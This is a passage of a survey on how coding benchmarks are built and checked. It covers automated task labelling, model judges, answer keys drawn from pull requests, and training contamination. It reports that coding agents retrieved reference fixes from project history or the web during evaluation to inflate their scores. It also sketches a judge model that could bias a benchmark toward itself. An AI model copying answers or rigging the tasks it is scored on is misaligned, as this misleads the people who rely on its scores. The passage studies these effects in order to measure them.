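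*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* compared SPICE with a plain prompt, two coding agents and a new method called ExLabel. ExLabel first judges tasks that people have already rated, compares its verdicts with theirs and records a short lesson from each task. For each new task, it looks up the three most relevant lessons. The table shows the results on Python tasks when every method used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. The correct answers are OpenAI's unanimous ratings after the cleaning described above, and the counts are calculated from the published error rates.

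| Method | Unclear statements found (of 18) | Clear statements wrongly flagged (of 282) | Unfair tests found (of 56) | Fair tests wrongly flagged (of 109) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 10 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Codex | 10 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| SPICE | 18 | 81 | 50 | 26 |
| ExLabel | 11 | 7 | 52 | 23 |

SPICE found every unclear statement but would have led the builder to discard 29% of the clear ones. Accuracy is a poor measure here because approving all 300 statements would have been 94% accurate without finding any flaws. For judging tests, giving the model guidance on what counts as unfair helped much more than letting an agent explore the repository. Results were worse in seven other languages, where SPICE wrongly flagged 48% of fair tests and ExLabel 30%.

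Producing both labels costs about $9 per 1,000 tasks with SPICE or ExLabel and $22 with Codex, low enough that a builder can choose among them by accuracy alone.

### What the automated labels are checked against

Most of these tools learn from OpenAI's 2024 ratings or use them as the standard. SPICE's checklist and ExLabel's lessons draw on them, and *SWE-rebench V2* calibrates its automatic quality filter against tasks that people had verified. A tool that matched the reviewers perfectly would also repeat their mistakes, and would have approved the 148 tasks that the later cleaning removed.

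A small model trained on SWE-rebench tasks selected by the ExLabel filter resolved 66.2% of SWE-bench Verified, outperforming one trained on the unfiltered tasks by 21.7%. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from better training tasks, because ExLabel had partly learned from the ratings that decided which tasks entered Verified. It may therefore also have selected tasks that resemble those in Verified.

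Tools that check for different faults flag largely different tasks. Of 644 tasks from SWE-Gym, SPICE flagged 143 and PAIChecker, which checks for mismatches between issue and pull request, flagged 281. Wang and colleagues report that both tools flagged 78 of these tasks. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 62, so passing one check is little evidence that a task would pass the other.

Faults that a benchmark's maintainers have independently decided to fix are a better standard. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to audit 168 benchmarks. The maintainers of one, Terminal-Bench 2, had proposed fixes for 21 specific faults, and the agent found 14 of these, or 17 counting partial matches. Of its 24 findings, 14 matched a proposed fix, and some of the other ten were real faults that the maintainers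 had not yet addressed. The agent also identified `pylint-4551` and `sympy-18199` as seriously flawed without access to OpenAI's account of them. It found more problems when it could read recorded attempts at a task as well as the task itself.

Checking whether a judge identifies the specific fault in a task is a stricter test than counting the tasks it flags, because a judge can flag a bad task for the wrong reason. Aggarwal and Hu cite Task Verification Bench, which found that counting every flagged task as a success can overstate an auditor's detection rate by up to 54 percentage points. Their own 89% detection rate is based on counting flagged tasks, although they later checked the flags by loosening the tests and rerunning patches.

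### Combining model judges

Aggarwal and Hu require both models to flag a task, the opposite of OpenAI's rule in 2024. GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 105 of the 112 tasks known to have overly strict tests, but also 17 of the 94 sound ones. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 100 of the bad tasks and 4 of the sound ones. The tasks flagged by both models came to the same totals, so GPT-6.1 Sol must have agreed with all of Claude's flags. Following OpenAI's rule and removing a task when either model objected would have caught five more bad tasks but lost 13 more sound ones.

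The second model therefore changed none of Claude's verdicts on these tasks. It gave some protection against a careless judge, but a builder couldn't have known in advance which of the two models would need correcting.

The pair's decision changed on 6 of 138 tasks when the same prompt was repeated. Replacing the detailed instructions with a single paragraph lowered the detection rate from 81% to 72% and raised false flags from 3% to 6%. The judges agreed with each other more often when they could see the gold patch, but they did not clearly become more accurate.

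### When the judge is also a contestant

A model that judges tasks may later be evaluated on the ones it approves. For example, a benchmark might have 100 tasks, ten of which accept only one of two reasonable designs. Models A and B each solve the other 90, and each uses the required design in a different five of the ten, so both score 95%. If A judges the tasks and flags a test as unfair only when its own solution would use the other design, it will remove the five tasks that it failed and B passed. On the remaining 95 tasks, A scores 100% and B scores 94.7%.

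Nobody has measured how large this bias is. Aggarwal and Hu used models from two companies, which helps only if the models' tendencies differ. As with the selection of hard tasks, a builder could use models that are not on the leaderboard, and could also publish the list of flagged tasks before testing the models to be ranked.

OpenAI's audit of Pro raises a similar concern, because OpenAI used its own agents to audit a benchmark on which its products compete. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on Pro in one independent index, against 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to welcome a finding that Pro was flawed. However, the human engineers judged more tasks broken than the agents did, so there is no sign that the agents were especially harsh.

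Outsiders can check such an audit only if they can see the individual verdicts. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes the audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI met part of this standard in 2024 by releasing every reviewer's ratings. Other researchers later used those ratings to find unfair tests that all three reviewers had approved.

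## Answer keys taken from edited files and review comments

Some benchmarks mined from pull requests test a narrower skill than repair, such as finding the code to change or reviewing someone else's change. Instead of using the project's tests as the grader, they take the right answers from the files a contributor edited, the comments reviewers left, or the suggestions an author acted on. A model's score then depends on how closely its answers match what those people did or wrote.

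### The files a contributor edited

*Cost-Effective Repository Exploration for Agentic Issue Localization* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) measures how well models find the files that need changing. Its benchmark, IssueLoc-Bench, gives an agent an issue and the repository as it stood just before the fix. The agent can search and read the files but not change them, and returns a ranked list of files to edit. The answer key is the set of files that the original fix changed.

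The two researchers kept a merged pull request only if it had a single commit and GitHub linked it to a single issue, so it is clear which change resolved the issue. The single-commit rule, like one-to-one pairing, probably favours small changes, because contributors often add commits when reviewers ask for revisions. The researchers also removed fixes that add or delete files. An agent can't point to a file that doesn't exist yet, but removing these fixes also excludes features that need a new file.

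This process produced 500 tasks from 153 repositories. A second set adapts 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table includes results for GLM-4.7-Flash, the best of the five models tested:

| | From Verified | From 153 other repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average files in the repository | 3,899 | 614 |
| Average files in the answer key | 1.24 | 2.27 |
| An edited file is among the model's first three | 77.6% | 84.0% |
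| The model's list matches the key exactly | 56.9% | 43.0% |

The model scored higher on the second set by one measure and lower by the other. When an answer key lists more files, it is easier to name at least one of them but harder to name them all, so the two measures can rank the sets differently by difficulty.

Sampling many repositories also made the comparisons between models more reliable. On the Verified tasks, Qwen3-Coder trailed GLM-4.7-Flash by 4.4 points on the first-three measure, but that gap was no longer distinguishable from zero when Al Awad and Ivanov accounted for the tasks being clustered in only 12 repositories. On the set drawn from many repositories, all four weaker models remained clearly behind.

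### Why an unedited file can be the right place

Suppose a web form passes an empty date to a function in another file, and the function crashes. One developer might make the form reject empty dates, while another might make the function accept them. Either could be a good fix, but the answer key contains only the file the actual contributor edited.

In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) ran each of three models several times on the same bugs, with and without suggestions about where to look. In 1,095 cases, a model solved a Verified task at least twice, and in 127 of these (11.6%) its successful patches edited different files. The key can exactly match at most one set of files, so exact matching would mark at least one successful patch wrong in each of the 127 cases.

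The figure could be too high, since some of those patches may be false acceptances and others may differ only by an unnecessary extra file. But different developers probably vary more than one model does when it repeats a task, so the figure could also be too low.

The same study examined 40 runs in which every suggested location was wrong according to the gold patch. In 23 of them, the agent made its main change in the suggested code, and nine of those patches passed the tests.

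*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) counts a bug as located only if the agent edits every file in the developer's patch, on the grounds that an agent that misses one can't produce a correct fix. The paper also acknowledges that equivalent patches may edit different files, which contradicts that reasoning. It defends the answer key by arguing that every agent is scored against the same one. This makes the results reproducible, but an agent that tends to edit other valid files still loses credit.

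The key can also contain files that the fix didn't need. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) defines four versions of the key for the same issues, and its main version leaves out tests, changelogs and build files. *Inquest* (2026) caps the key at 50 files, because a commit that updates the licence notice in every file would make any guess correct.

Al Awad and Ivanov acknowledge that their key lists the files changed in one fix, and that another valid fix might change other files. I therefore trust the first-three measure more than the exact match. Naming an edited file is good evidence that the agent is looking in the right area, but failing to name one is weaker evidence that it is looking in the wrong area.

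Even a perfect list of the files to edit may do little to help a model fix an issue. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna which files the gold patch edits, its resolve rate on Verified rose only from 73.4% to 74.2%. The gain was larger, from 68.4% to 72.4%, after they removed clues about where the fix belonged from the issues.

### Review comments turned into tests

The obvious answer key for code review is what human reviewers wrote, but comparing the wording doesn't work well because two people can describe the same problem in very different words. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) instead turns each comment into a test to build a benchmark called c-CRAB.

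In one example, a reviewer pointed out that a function for checking keyboard layouts would crash on the input `[1]`. The test for this comment calls the function with `[1]` and checks that it returns False. It fails on the code under review and passes on the version the author revised to address the comment.

c-CRAB evaluates a review tool by having it comment on the original pull request. A separate coding agent then revises the code using only those comments, and the benchmark runs the tests on the revised code. Codex described the keyboard problem in words so different that its comment scored zero on one common measure of text overlap, but the agent used the comment to write a revision that passed.

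Most human comments did not make it into the benchmark:

| Stage | Pull requests | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 671 | 1,313 |
| A language model judges the comment specific and checkable | 410 | 595 |
| A test fails before the author's change and passes after it | 339 | 481 |
| A coding agent passes the test when given the human comment | 184 | 234 |

The paper gives the number of repositories as 56 in one place and 67 in another.

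The first filter removes thanks and small talk, which no tool should have to reproduce, but it also removes questions and any concern that a test can't settle. A reviewer who asks whether a feature belongs in the project may prevent more trouble than one who spots a crash. The second filter requires a version of the code that addresses the comment, so it excludes good advice that the author ignored.

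The last filter guarantees human reviewers a score of 100%, because it keeps only comments that led the agent to pass. The paper describes the difference between this score and the tools' 20% to 32% as a clear gap between human and automated review. Before that filter, the human comments led the agent to pass only 234 of 481 tests, or 49%. The tools' scores on the same 481 tests are unknown, so the real gap is also unknown.

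### When the test looks for one particular fix

Only 42 of the 234 tests run the code and check what it does. The other 192 inspect the source text, for example to see whether a certain name appears in it, so they can reject correct solutions, just as overly strict project tests can.

In a pull request to PostHog, an analytics program, the author added a field for a list of column names and limited it to 200 characters. A reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit, because three 60-character names would not fit. Claude Code also warned about the limit but suggested raising it, so code revised to follow its suggestion failed a test that checks for the word `TextField`.

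Zhang, Ruan and colleagues present this as a strength of their method, because only the human reviewer's suggestion removes the limit. But in the line of code they print, the limit applies to each name separately, so three 60-character names would fit easily. The tool still failed, although it described the risk more accurately than the reviewer did.

The two kinds of test also rank the tools differently:

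| Tool | Tests that run the code | Tests that inspect the text | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Codex comes last overall but ties for first on the tests that run the code. There are only 42 of those tests, so the tie is weak evidence that the three tools are equally good. The overall ranking does, however, depend on the tests that look for particular text.

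### Valid remarks that no human made

Human review comments are seldom wrong. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a study of reviews of the instruction files that projects write for coding agents, checked 1,987 substantive human comments and confirmed only 25 as false. The larger problem with the answer key is that reviewers don't write down everything wrong with a pull request.

This matters most if a benchmark calculates precision by counting every unmatched comment as an error. On average, the four tools in c-CRAB made 882 comments each and passed about 59 of the 234 tests. If each pass came from one comment, their precision would be about 7%. Yet when two annotators read 92 of the tools' comments on six pull requests, they judged 77 (84%) useful.

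c-CRAB avoids this problem by not penalising extra comments, but that rewards tools for commenting more. Claude Code made 1,336 comments to Codex's 324, which gave it many more chances to raise the reviewer's concern. A developer who had to read them all might prefer the shorter review.

*SWE-PRBench* (2026) uses a language model to sort each of the tool's comments into one of three groups: those that match a human comment, those that are correct but missing from the key, and those that are false or refer to code that wasn't in the tool's input. The benchmark doesn't count the second group as fabrications. *AACR-Bench* (2026) expands the key with comments that models wrote and experts verified.

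Experts also miss issues. In *CODEREVIEWBENCH*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) examined 50 pull requests for which experts had listed 136 issues. They found 41 further concerns that were missing from the list, each raised by at least three independent families of tools. The tools' agreement could reflect shared mistakes, but a manual check of the most frequently raised concerns found that many were real bugs. At least three issues on the experts' list were wrong or debatable.

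### What authors do with a suggestion

The main part of CodeReviewBench uses the fixes developers make after a review as its answer key. Each day, it collects public pull requests on which an AI review tool has commented. A language model lists the tool's suggestions and the problems developers fixed afterwards, then matches the two lists. Precision is the share of suggestions that match a fix, and recall is the share of fixes that match a suggestion.

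The argument for this key is that authors know their project's priorities and outside experts don't. The difficulty is that authors often do nothing visible. Of 518,000 merged pull requests with an automated review, more than half show no human activity after the review, and nobody can tell whether the author rejected the suggestions or never read them. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues therefore apply filters one after another:

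| Rule | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| Merged, with a review by a tracked tool | 100% |
| Not opened by a bot | 88.6% |
| At most 50 for each combination of author, repository and tool | 83.8% |
| A person commented or committed after the review | 41.3% |
| Optional: the repository has more than two human contributors | 20.2% |
| Optional: someone other than the author also reviewed it | 9.3% |

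Filters this strict could have produced the ranking themselves. To test this, the researchers compared rankings under six combinations of filters, from none to the strictest, and found a correlation of at least 0.78 between every pair of rankings. When they dropped the requirement for human activity, average precision fell only from 59.6% to 59.2%.

The second result shows little about what authors thought of the suggestions they left unanswered. Dropping the requirement lets in about 220,000 more pull requests, but only about 10,600 more are scored, presumably because most of the added ones contain no action to match.

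Checks against outside evidence are more informative. Tools' scores on the benchmark changed suddenly eight times, and five of those changes coincided with product updates that the vendors had announced. Across 11 tools, the benchmark's precision ranking correlated at 0.69 with the ranking on the 50 expert-labelled pull requests, although with so few tools the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94. For F1, the benchmark's default measure, the correlation was −0.05. The paper explains that pull request authors fix problems selectively while experts try to list them all, so recall means something different in each setting. The precision ranking therefore deserves more weight than the F1 ranking.

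In another check, experts rated 150 comments without being told whether the author had acted on them. Tools with more accurate comments tended to have higher precision (correlation 0.69). But the experts could see later commits. Of the 91 comments counted as identifying real issues, 55 had been rated only partly accurate, and the researchers counted these because the expert's explanation mentioned a later change, such as one that had already fixed the problem. The experts' ratings therefore depended partly on the behaviour they were supposed to check.

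Several of the researchers also have a stake in the results. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which maintains the benchmark, and two work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools it ranks. The code and a sample of the data are public, so outsiders can check part of the work.

### Ignored suggestions are not always wrong

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, read 470 discussions in which the code's author had replied to an AI reviewer's comment but nobody had marked the comment as resolved. In 114 cases the developer had accepted the comment. In 112 the code was a deliberate choice, in 67 the suggestion was incorrect, and in 25 the developer postponed the work.

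CodeReviewBench checks for changes in the code instead of the "resolved" mark, so it should identify many of the accepted comments. It would still count a postponed suggestion as an error, even if the author fixed the problem in the next pull request. Suggestions that the author deliberately declined are harder to judge, because a suggestion can be technically sound but of no use to the project. In such cases, the author's decision may be a better answer key than an expert's opinion.

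### Comparing the three keys

| Answer key | What earns credit | Good answers it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files | Naming a file the contributor changed | Another file where a fix would work |
| Review comments | Raising a concern that a reviewer raised | A real problem that reviewers overlooked |
| Authors' actions | Suggesting something that a developer then fixed | Sound advice that the author postponed or never read |

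Each answer key records which files developers edited or what reviewers wrote in one pull request, and other choices could have been just as good. Matching the key is therefore better evidence that an answer is good than differing from it is evidence that an answer is bad.

An incomplete key can still rank tools fairly if it misses a similar share of each tool's good answers. It becomes unfair when one tool's good answers differ more from what the developers did than other tools' good answers do. Builders can look for this by having people judge a sample of each tool's unmatched answers. For edited files, they could also collect several patches that pass the tests, check that the patches are correct, and accept the files changed by any of them.

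## Contamination and leaked answers

The answer to almost every mined task was public before anyone added the task to a benchmark. The merged pull request contains the fix and its tests, and the project's current code usually still includes them. Contamination occurs when a model is exposed during training to the task, its solution or the code around it. Answer leakage occurs when the solution is available to the model during evaluation. Both can raise a resolve rate without any gain in skill. Evaluators can block a website to limit leakage, but they can't easily remove what a model has already memorized.

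### What a model may have seen

| What the model had access to | What it can gain | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| The repository, in training | The project's layout, names and habits, and later versions that include the fix | Every task from that project |
| The issue and its fix, in training | The patch itself, including names that the issue omits | That task |
| The published benchmark, in training | The statement, gold patch and hidden tests, together in one record | Every task in the benchmark |
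| The answer, during the test | A solution to copy | Every task whose answer the agent finds |

A model's familiarity with a repository doesn't always make its score misleading. A high score on Django tasks is a fair guide for someone who uses the model to work on Django, because they benefit from what it knows about the project. The same score is too optimistic for a company whose code no model has seen. Remembering or copying a particular fix is less useful than knowing the repository, because it helps only with problems someone has already solved.

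Exposure to a task's fix doesn't necessarily change a model's score. Suppose a model remembers the fixes for 30 of 100 tasks but could have solved 24 of those 30 without the memory. Its score is then six points too high, not 30. Researchers therefore have to measure exposure separately from its effect on the score.

### Asking models what they remember

In February 2026, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details from each model, and could change its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. When the evidence of contamination looked strong, another judge checked whether GPT-5 had revealed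 too much itself.

OpenAI found that all three models could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. It published one example from each model, some more convincing than others.

GPT-5.2 received the ID of `django-11451` and part of the issue's title, about not querying the database when the username is missing. It produced the condition the pull request added, `if username is None or password is None`. The hint didn't mention the password, so that half probably came from memory. OpenAI calls the answer the exact gold patch, but the model put the condition in the wrong place. Some programs pass the login name under another label, such as `email`, and Django copies it into `username` early in the function. The gold patch checks for a missing name after that step, while GPT-5.2's version checks before it and would reject those logins.

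Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, along with the four lines of code beneath it. The pull request for the benchmark task `astropy-13236` deleted those lines, but they were in Astropy's public code until then, and any solver can read them at the base commit. The quotation therefore shows that the model had learned the repository, but not that it had seen the fix.

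The clearest evidence that a model was exposed to a fix comes from Gemini 3 Flash. Given only the ID `django-11099`, it named the right file and line numbers and correctly replaced `$` with `\Z` in the pattern for valid usernames. The ID contains the pull request's number, so the model could have learned the fix from the pull request or from the published benchmark.

Probes like these can prove exposure, but a model that fails to recall a fix may still have been trained on it. They also don't measure the effect of exposure on scores. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks showed strong contamination.

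Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, ran a similar probe with human experts. The experts split each issue into pieces, revealed them from general to specific, and checked each reply for details not in the prompt. For every model tested, more than 65% of the Verified tasks showed clear signs of exposure. In more than 18%, the model recalled concrete parts of the patch or tests.

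The 65% appears to include tasks for which a model named only the affected file or function. Someone who knows Django well could often guess that from the issue. The 18% is harder to explain as guessing. Repeating the probe on issues newer than the models would show how often guessing alone produces such answers.

### A parameter from the release notes

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. One was `django-14725`, whose tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task statement doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that such a parameter might have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from Django's release notes, which list changes in each version.

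Training on a later version of Django and its documentation was enough to reveal the missing requirement to the model, even if it had never seen the issue, the pull request or the benchmark. Removing every SWE-bench task from the training data would not have prevented this.

The example also shows how contamination can hide flawed tests. A model that recalls the release notes can pass `django-14725`, but a capable model that doesn't would probably fail. If exposure explained all 31 solutions, it would have added 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, about as much as the best score on Verified had risen in the previous six months.

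### Naming the file without seeing the code

A model that has never seen a project should struggle to name the buggy file from the issue alone. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the project's name and the issue text and asked which file to edit. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched a file in the gold patch. The best model, OpenAI's o3, was correct on 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

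Some issues mention the file, and many project layouts are predictable, so 76% means little without a comparison. Liang and colleagues repeated the test on other sets of tasks. The table averages the results for all ten models:

| Tasks | Number | All issues | Issues without file paths or import statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 63.5% | 56.8% |
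| Newer tasks from the same projects | 217 | 50.0% | 39.0% |
| Seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50.4% | 37.4% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised particular tasks and are also biased towards the repositories in SWE-bench. The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. The models had an advantage only on older tasks from those repositories. On newer ones, they did about as well as on other popular projects, so familiarity with the repositories gave them no visible advantage.

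Besides memory, the reason could be that older issues concern more obvious files, or that the projects have reorganised their code since the models were trained. Some of the newer tasks may also be contaminated, since they probably appeared before the newest models were trained.

In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the gold patch changes and asked the models to write them again. The models saw the issue, the functions' names and the rest of the file. The researchers measured copying as the share of five-token sequences in the answer that also appear in the real code, a token being a word or a piece of one:

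overlap = matching five-token sequences / all five-token sequences in the answer

Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap on Verified, at 34.9%. Its overlap was 18.2% on newer tasks from the same projects and 13.9% on the other Python projects. Correct solutions naturally share some text with the original, so the differences between the sets are more informative than any single figure.

The researchers also gave models the code just before each changed passage and asked them to continue it, without showing the issue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the Verified tasks, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. Nearly a third of those tasks need only one or two changed lines, so some matches could be lucky guesses. The test covered only Verified and included no newer tasks for comparison.

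### Renaming a familiar repository

If a model relies on memory, changing the familiar parts of a repository should lower its score even when the bug stays the same. Chen and colleagues made four kinds of change:

1. They rewrote the problem statement without changing its meaning.
2. They renamed the project's own files, functions and classes. For example, `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite` everywhere the agent looked.
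3. They changed the order of functions and classes within the files that the gold patch edits.
4. They rewrote code near the fix so that it looked different but behaved the same.

For the renaming, a program translated back and forth between the agent's version and the real repository. After reordering or rewriting code, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that existing features still worked and the bug was still there. They made three versions of each task and averaged the results.

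| Model | Original | All four changes | Fall in points | Fall from renaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 | Not reported |

The Gemini result covers only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its larger fall isn't directly comparable with the others.

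Renaming had the largest effect on the three models tested on each change separately. Rewriting the statement had no effect on two of them and lowered DeepSeek's score by two points, while rewriting the code near the fix lowered scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points. This suggests that the models benefited more from familiarity with the repositories than from having memorized the code around a particular bug.

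The agents' actions fit this explanation. For the two models with a detailed breakdown of actions, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the repository, and the rest into editing and testing. On one Django task, the agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and still submitted the same patch.

However, renaming also removes information that a newcomer could use. Any programmer can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the class probably holds the results of a query, but would be misled by `LedgerSuite`. Even a developer who had never seen Django would work more slowly with the new names.

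To check whether the changes simply made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after its release. The model resolved 19 tasks (17.27%) both before and after the changes, but it used 22% more input text on the changed versions, so they still took more work.

This only weakly supports the memory explanation. On Verified, the model lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss here would have been four or five tasks, which random variation could easily hide in a sample this small. A stronger test would compare the performance drop on Verified tasks that a model recalled in detail with the drop on those it didn't recall at all.

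Another approach is to remove contaminated tasks and recalculate the scores. When *BenchChecker* (2026) did this for the top ten submissions, resolve rates fell by up to 11.8% on Verified and 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These appear to be relative falls, so a score of 80% on Verified would drop to about 71%. The fall exceeded 20% on Verified tasks estimated to take one to four hours and was below 10% on shorter ones, as one would expect if memory helps most on difficult problems. But removing any tasks that agents solve more often than average lowers the score, even if the agents didn't solve those tasks from memory.

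### Comparing old tasks with new ones

If models solve issues partly by remembering them from training, they should do worse on issues that appeared afterwards. Jimenez and colleagues tested this in 2023 by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. But those models resolved so few tasks that even a large benefit from memory could have gone unnoticed, so we can infer little about later models from this result.

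Badertdinov and colleagues compared scores on Verified with scores on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. All seven models did worse on the newer tasks. For example, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 resolved 39.7% of Verified but 21.3% of the newer set.

Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the SWE-bench Verified scores. But Verified and SWE-rebench draw on different projects, and developers reviewed Verified's tasks for clear statements and fair tests, while SWE-rebench relied on automated checks. The researchers acknowledge that flawed tasks could lower success rates on SWE-rebench.

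Comparing two versions of the same model removes part of this problem, because both versions face the same two sets of tasks:

| Version of DeepSeek-V3 | Verified | SWE-rebench, January 2025 | SWE-rebench, March–April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 35.2% | 19.1% | 21.9% |
| March 2025 | 39.7% | 21.7% | 21.3% |
| Change in points | +4.5 | +2.6 | −0.6 |

The later version improved more on Verified than on either newer set. Contamination would produce this pattern, but DeepSeek could also have improved the model on the kind of work Verified contains. Each newer set has only a little over 100 tasks, so the difference could also be due to chance.

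SWE-bench-Live is a larger dated collection of 1,319 tasks created between January 2024 and April 2025, drawn from 93 repositories. Zhang and colleagues found that the same agent and model consistently did worse on it than on SWE-bench, and suggest overfitting to the older benchmark as an explanation. But within SWE-bench-Live, they found no clear link between a task's date and how often agents resolved it. The lower scores may therefore be due as much to the different projects as to the newer dates.

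Newer tasks can also be easier. *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) tested models on bugs in LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on issues fixed after their release than on the full set of recent issues. The newer issues included fewer medium and hard cases, which may explain the difference. On the newer issues, experts also rejected every passing patch from one of the two agents, so those passes weren't evidence of skill.

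A better comparison would match old and new tasks by project, type and estimated difficulty, then check whether each model's score drops at its own training cutoff. If contamination causes the drop, it should occur at different dates for models with different cutoffs, whereas a change in the tasks themselves would affect all the models at the same date.

### Answers in the problem statement

Aleithan and colleagues found that about a third of the passing SWE-agent patches they examined were for tasks that contained their own solution. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found several Verified issues that describe the gold patch exactly, including the files to change.

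This study calls issues that contain a suggested fix "arguably allowable", since the reporter may have worked out the fix and the original contributor could read it too. A model that applies the suggestion has done what the reporter asked, but readers may wrongly take its success as evidence that it diagnosed the bug. Benchmark builders can label these tasks and report their results separately instead of deleting them.

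Builders can use dates to exclude comments written after the fix, which the contributor couldn't have used. They should also check whether anyone later edited the issue's description, since a copy downloaded today may contain information added after work began.

### How far scores fall when access is closed

A coding agent may also find the answer in the project's history or on the web, so several evaluators now block both. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a model developer, says that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used had this problem. The developer ran corrected versions and checked its agents' runs for copying. CAIS also blocks project history and code-hosting sites when it runs SWE-Bench Pro, but warns that its precautions may be incomplete.

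Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, measured the effect for Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Jain ran the same models with normal access and then with project history removed and internet access restricted:

| Model | Benchmark | Normal access | Restricted access | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-Bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
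| Composer 2.5 | SWE-Bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Opus 4.6 also lost less than one point on Pro. Because the newer model gained more from normal access, leakage exaggerated the progress between versions. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with normal access and by 6.0 with restricted access, so restricting access removed about 60% of the apparent improvement.

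The restrictions also changed the ranking. Among 18 combinations of model and effort setting on Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. GPT models generally lost less than Opus 4.8 and Composer did.

A model that copies an answer may have been able to solve the task without it. Jain used another model to review 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on Pro and found that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. Those runs account for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's 87.1% score, but restricting access lowered the score by only 14 points. Opus 4.8 could therefore probably solve around three quarters of those tasks without the answer.

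*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. With normal access, one leading model copied the reference solution in 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of those tasks after the researchers closed access. The other 114 would have added nearly 16 percentage points to a score on the 731 public tasks.

Some of the fall in these experiments may occur because restricting the web can also block documentation that a developer would normally consult. Jain allowed agents to download packages but little else, and describes the falls as a proxy for the effect of leakage. The size of the effect also varies with the prompt. In Jain's tests, the model tried to find the answer more often when the instructions told it to keep working without stopping.

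Cursor has a commercial interest in these comparisons because it sells a coding product and promotes its own private benchmark. But its model, Composer 2.5, lost more on Pro than any other model in the study, so the results don't simply favour the company.

Dan and colleagues revised the benchmark by repairing 391 of the old tasks and discarding 89, which left 642. They also restricted access, so the agent can contact only the model it is using during a run. After the run, the benchmark grades the patch in a fresh copy of the environment, so changes outside the patch don't count. Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks under these conditions. The agent couldn't have looked up the fixes during the test, but the score could still partly reflect memorized fixes. Dan and colleagues note that the repositories and fixes are older than the models.

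### What the defences protect against

| Defence | Training on the repository | Training on the issue and fix | Training on the benchmark | Answer found during the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | No | Yes, for models trained earlier | Yes, for models trained earlier | No |
| Copyleft licences | Only if developers leave the code out | Only if developers leave the code out | Not reliably | No |
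| Private repositories | Yes, while they stay private | Yes, while they stay private | Yes, if the tasks stay private too | Yes, if the agent can't reach the private history |
| Held-out tasks from public repositories | No | No | Yes | No |
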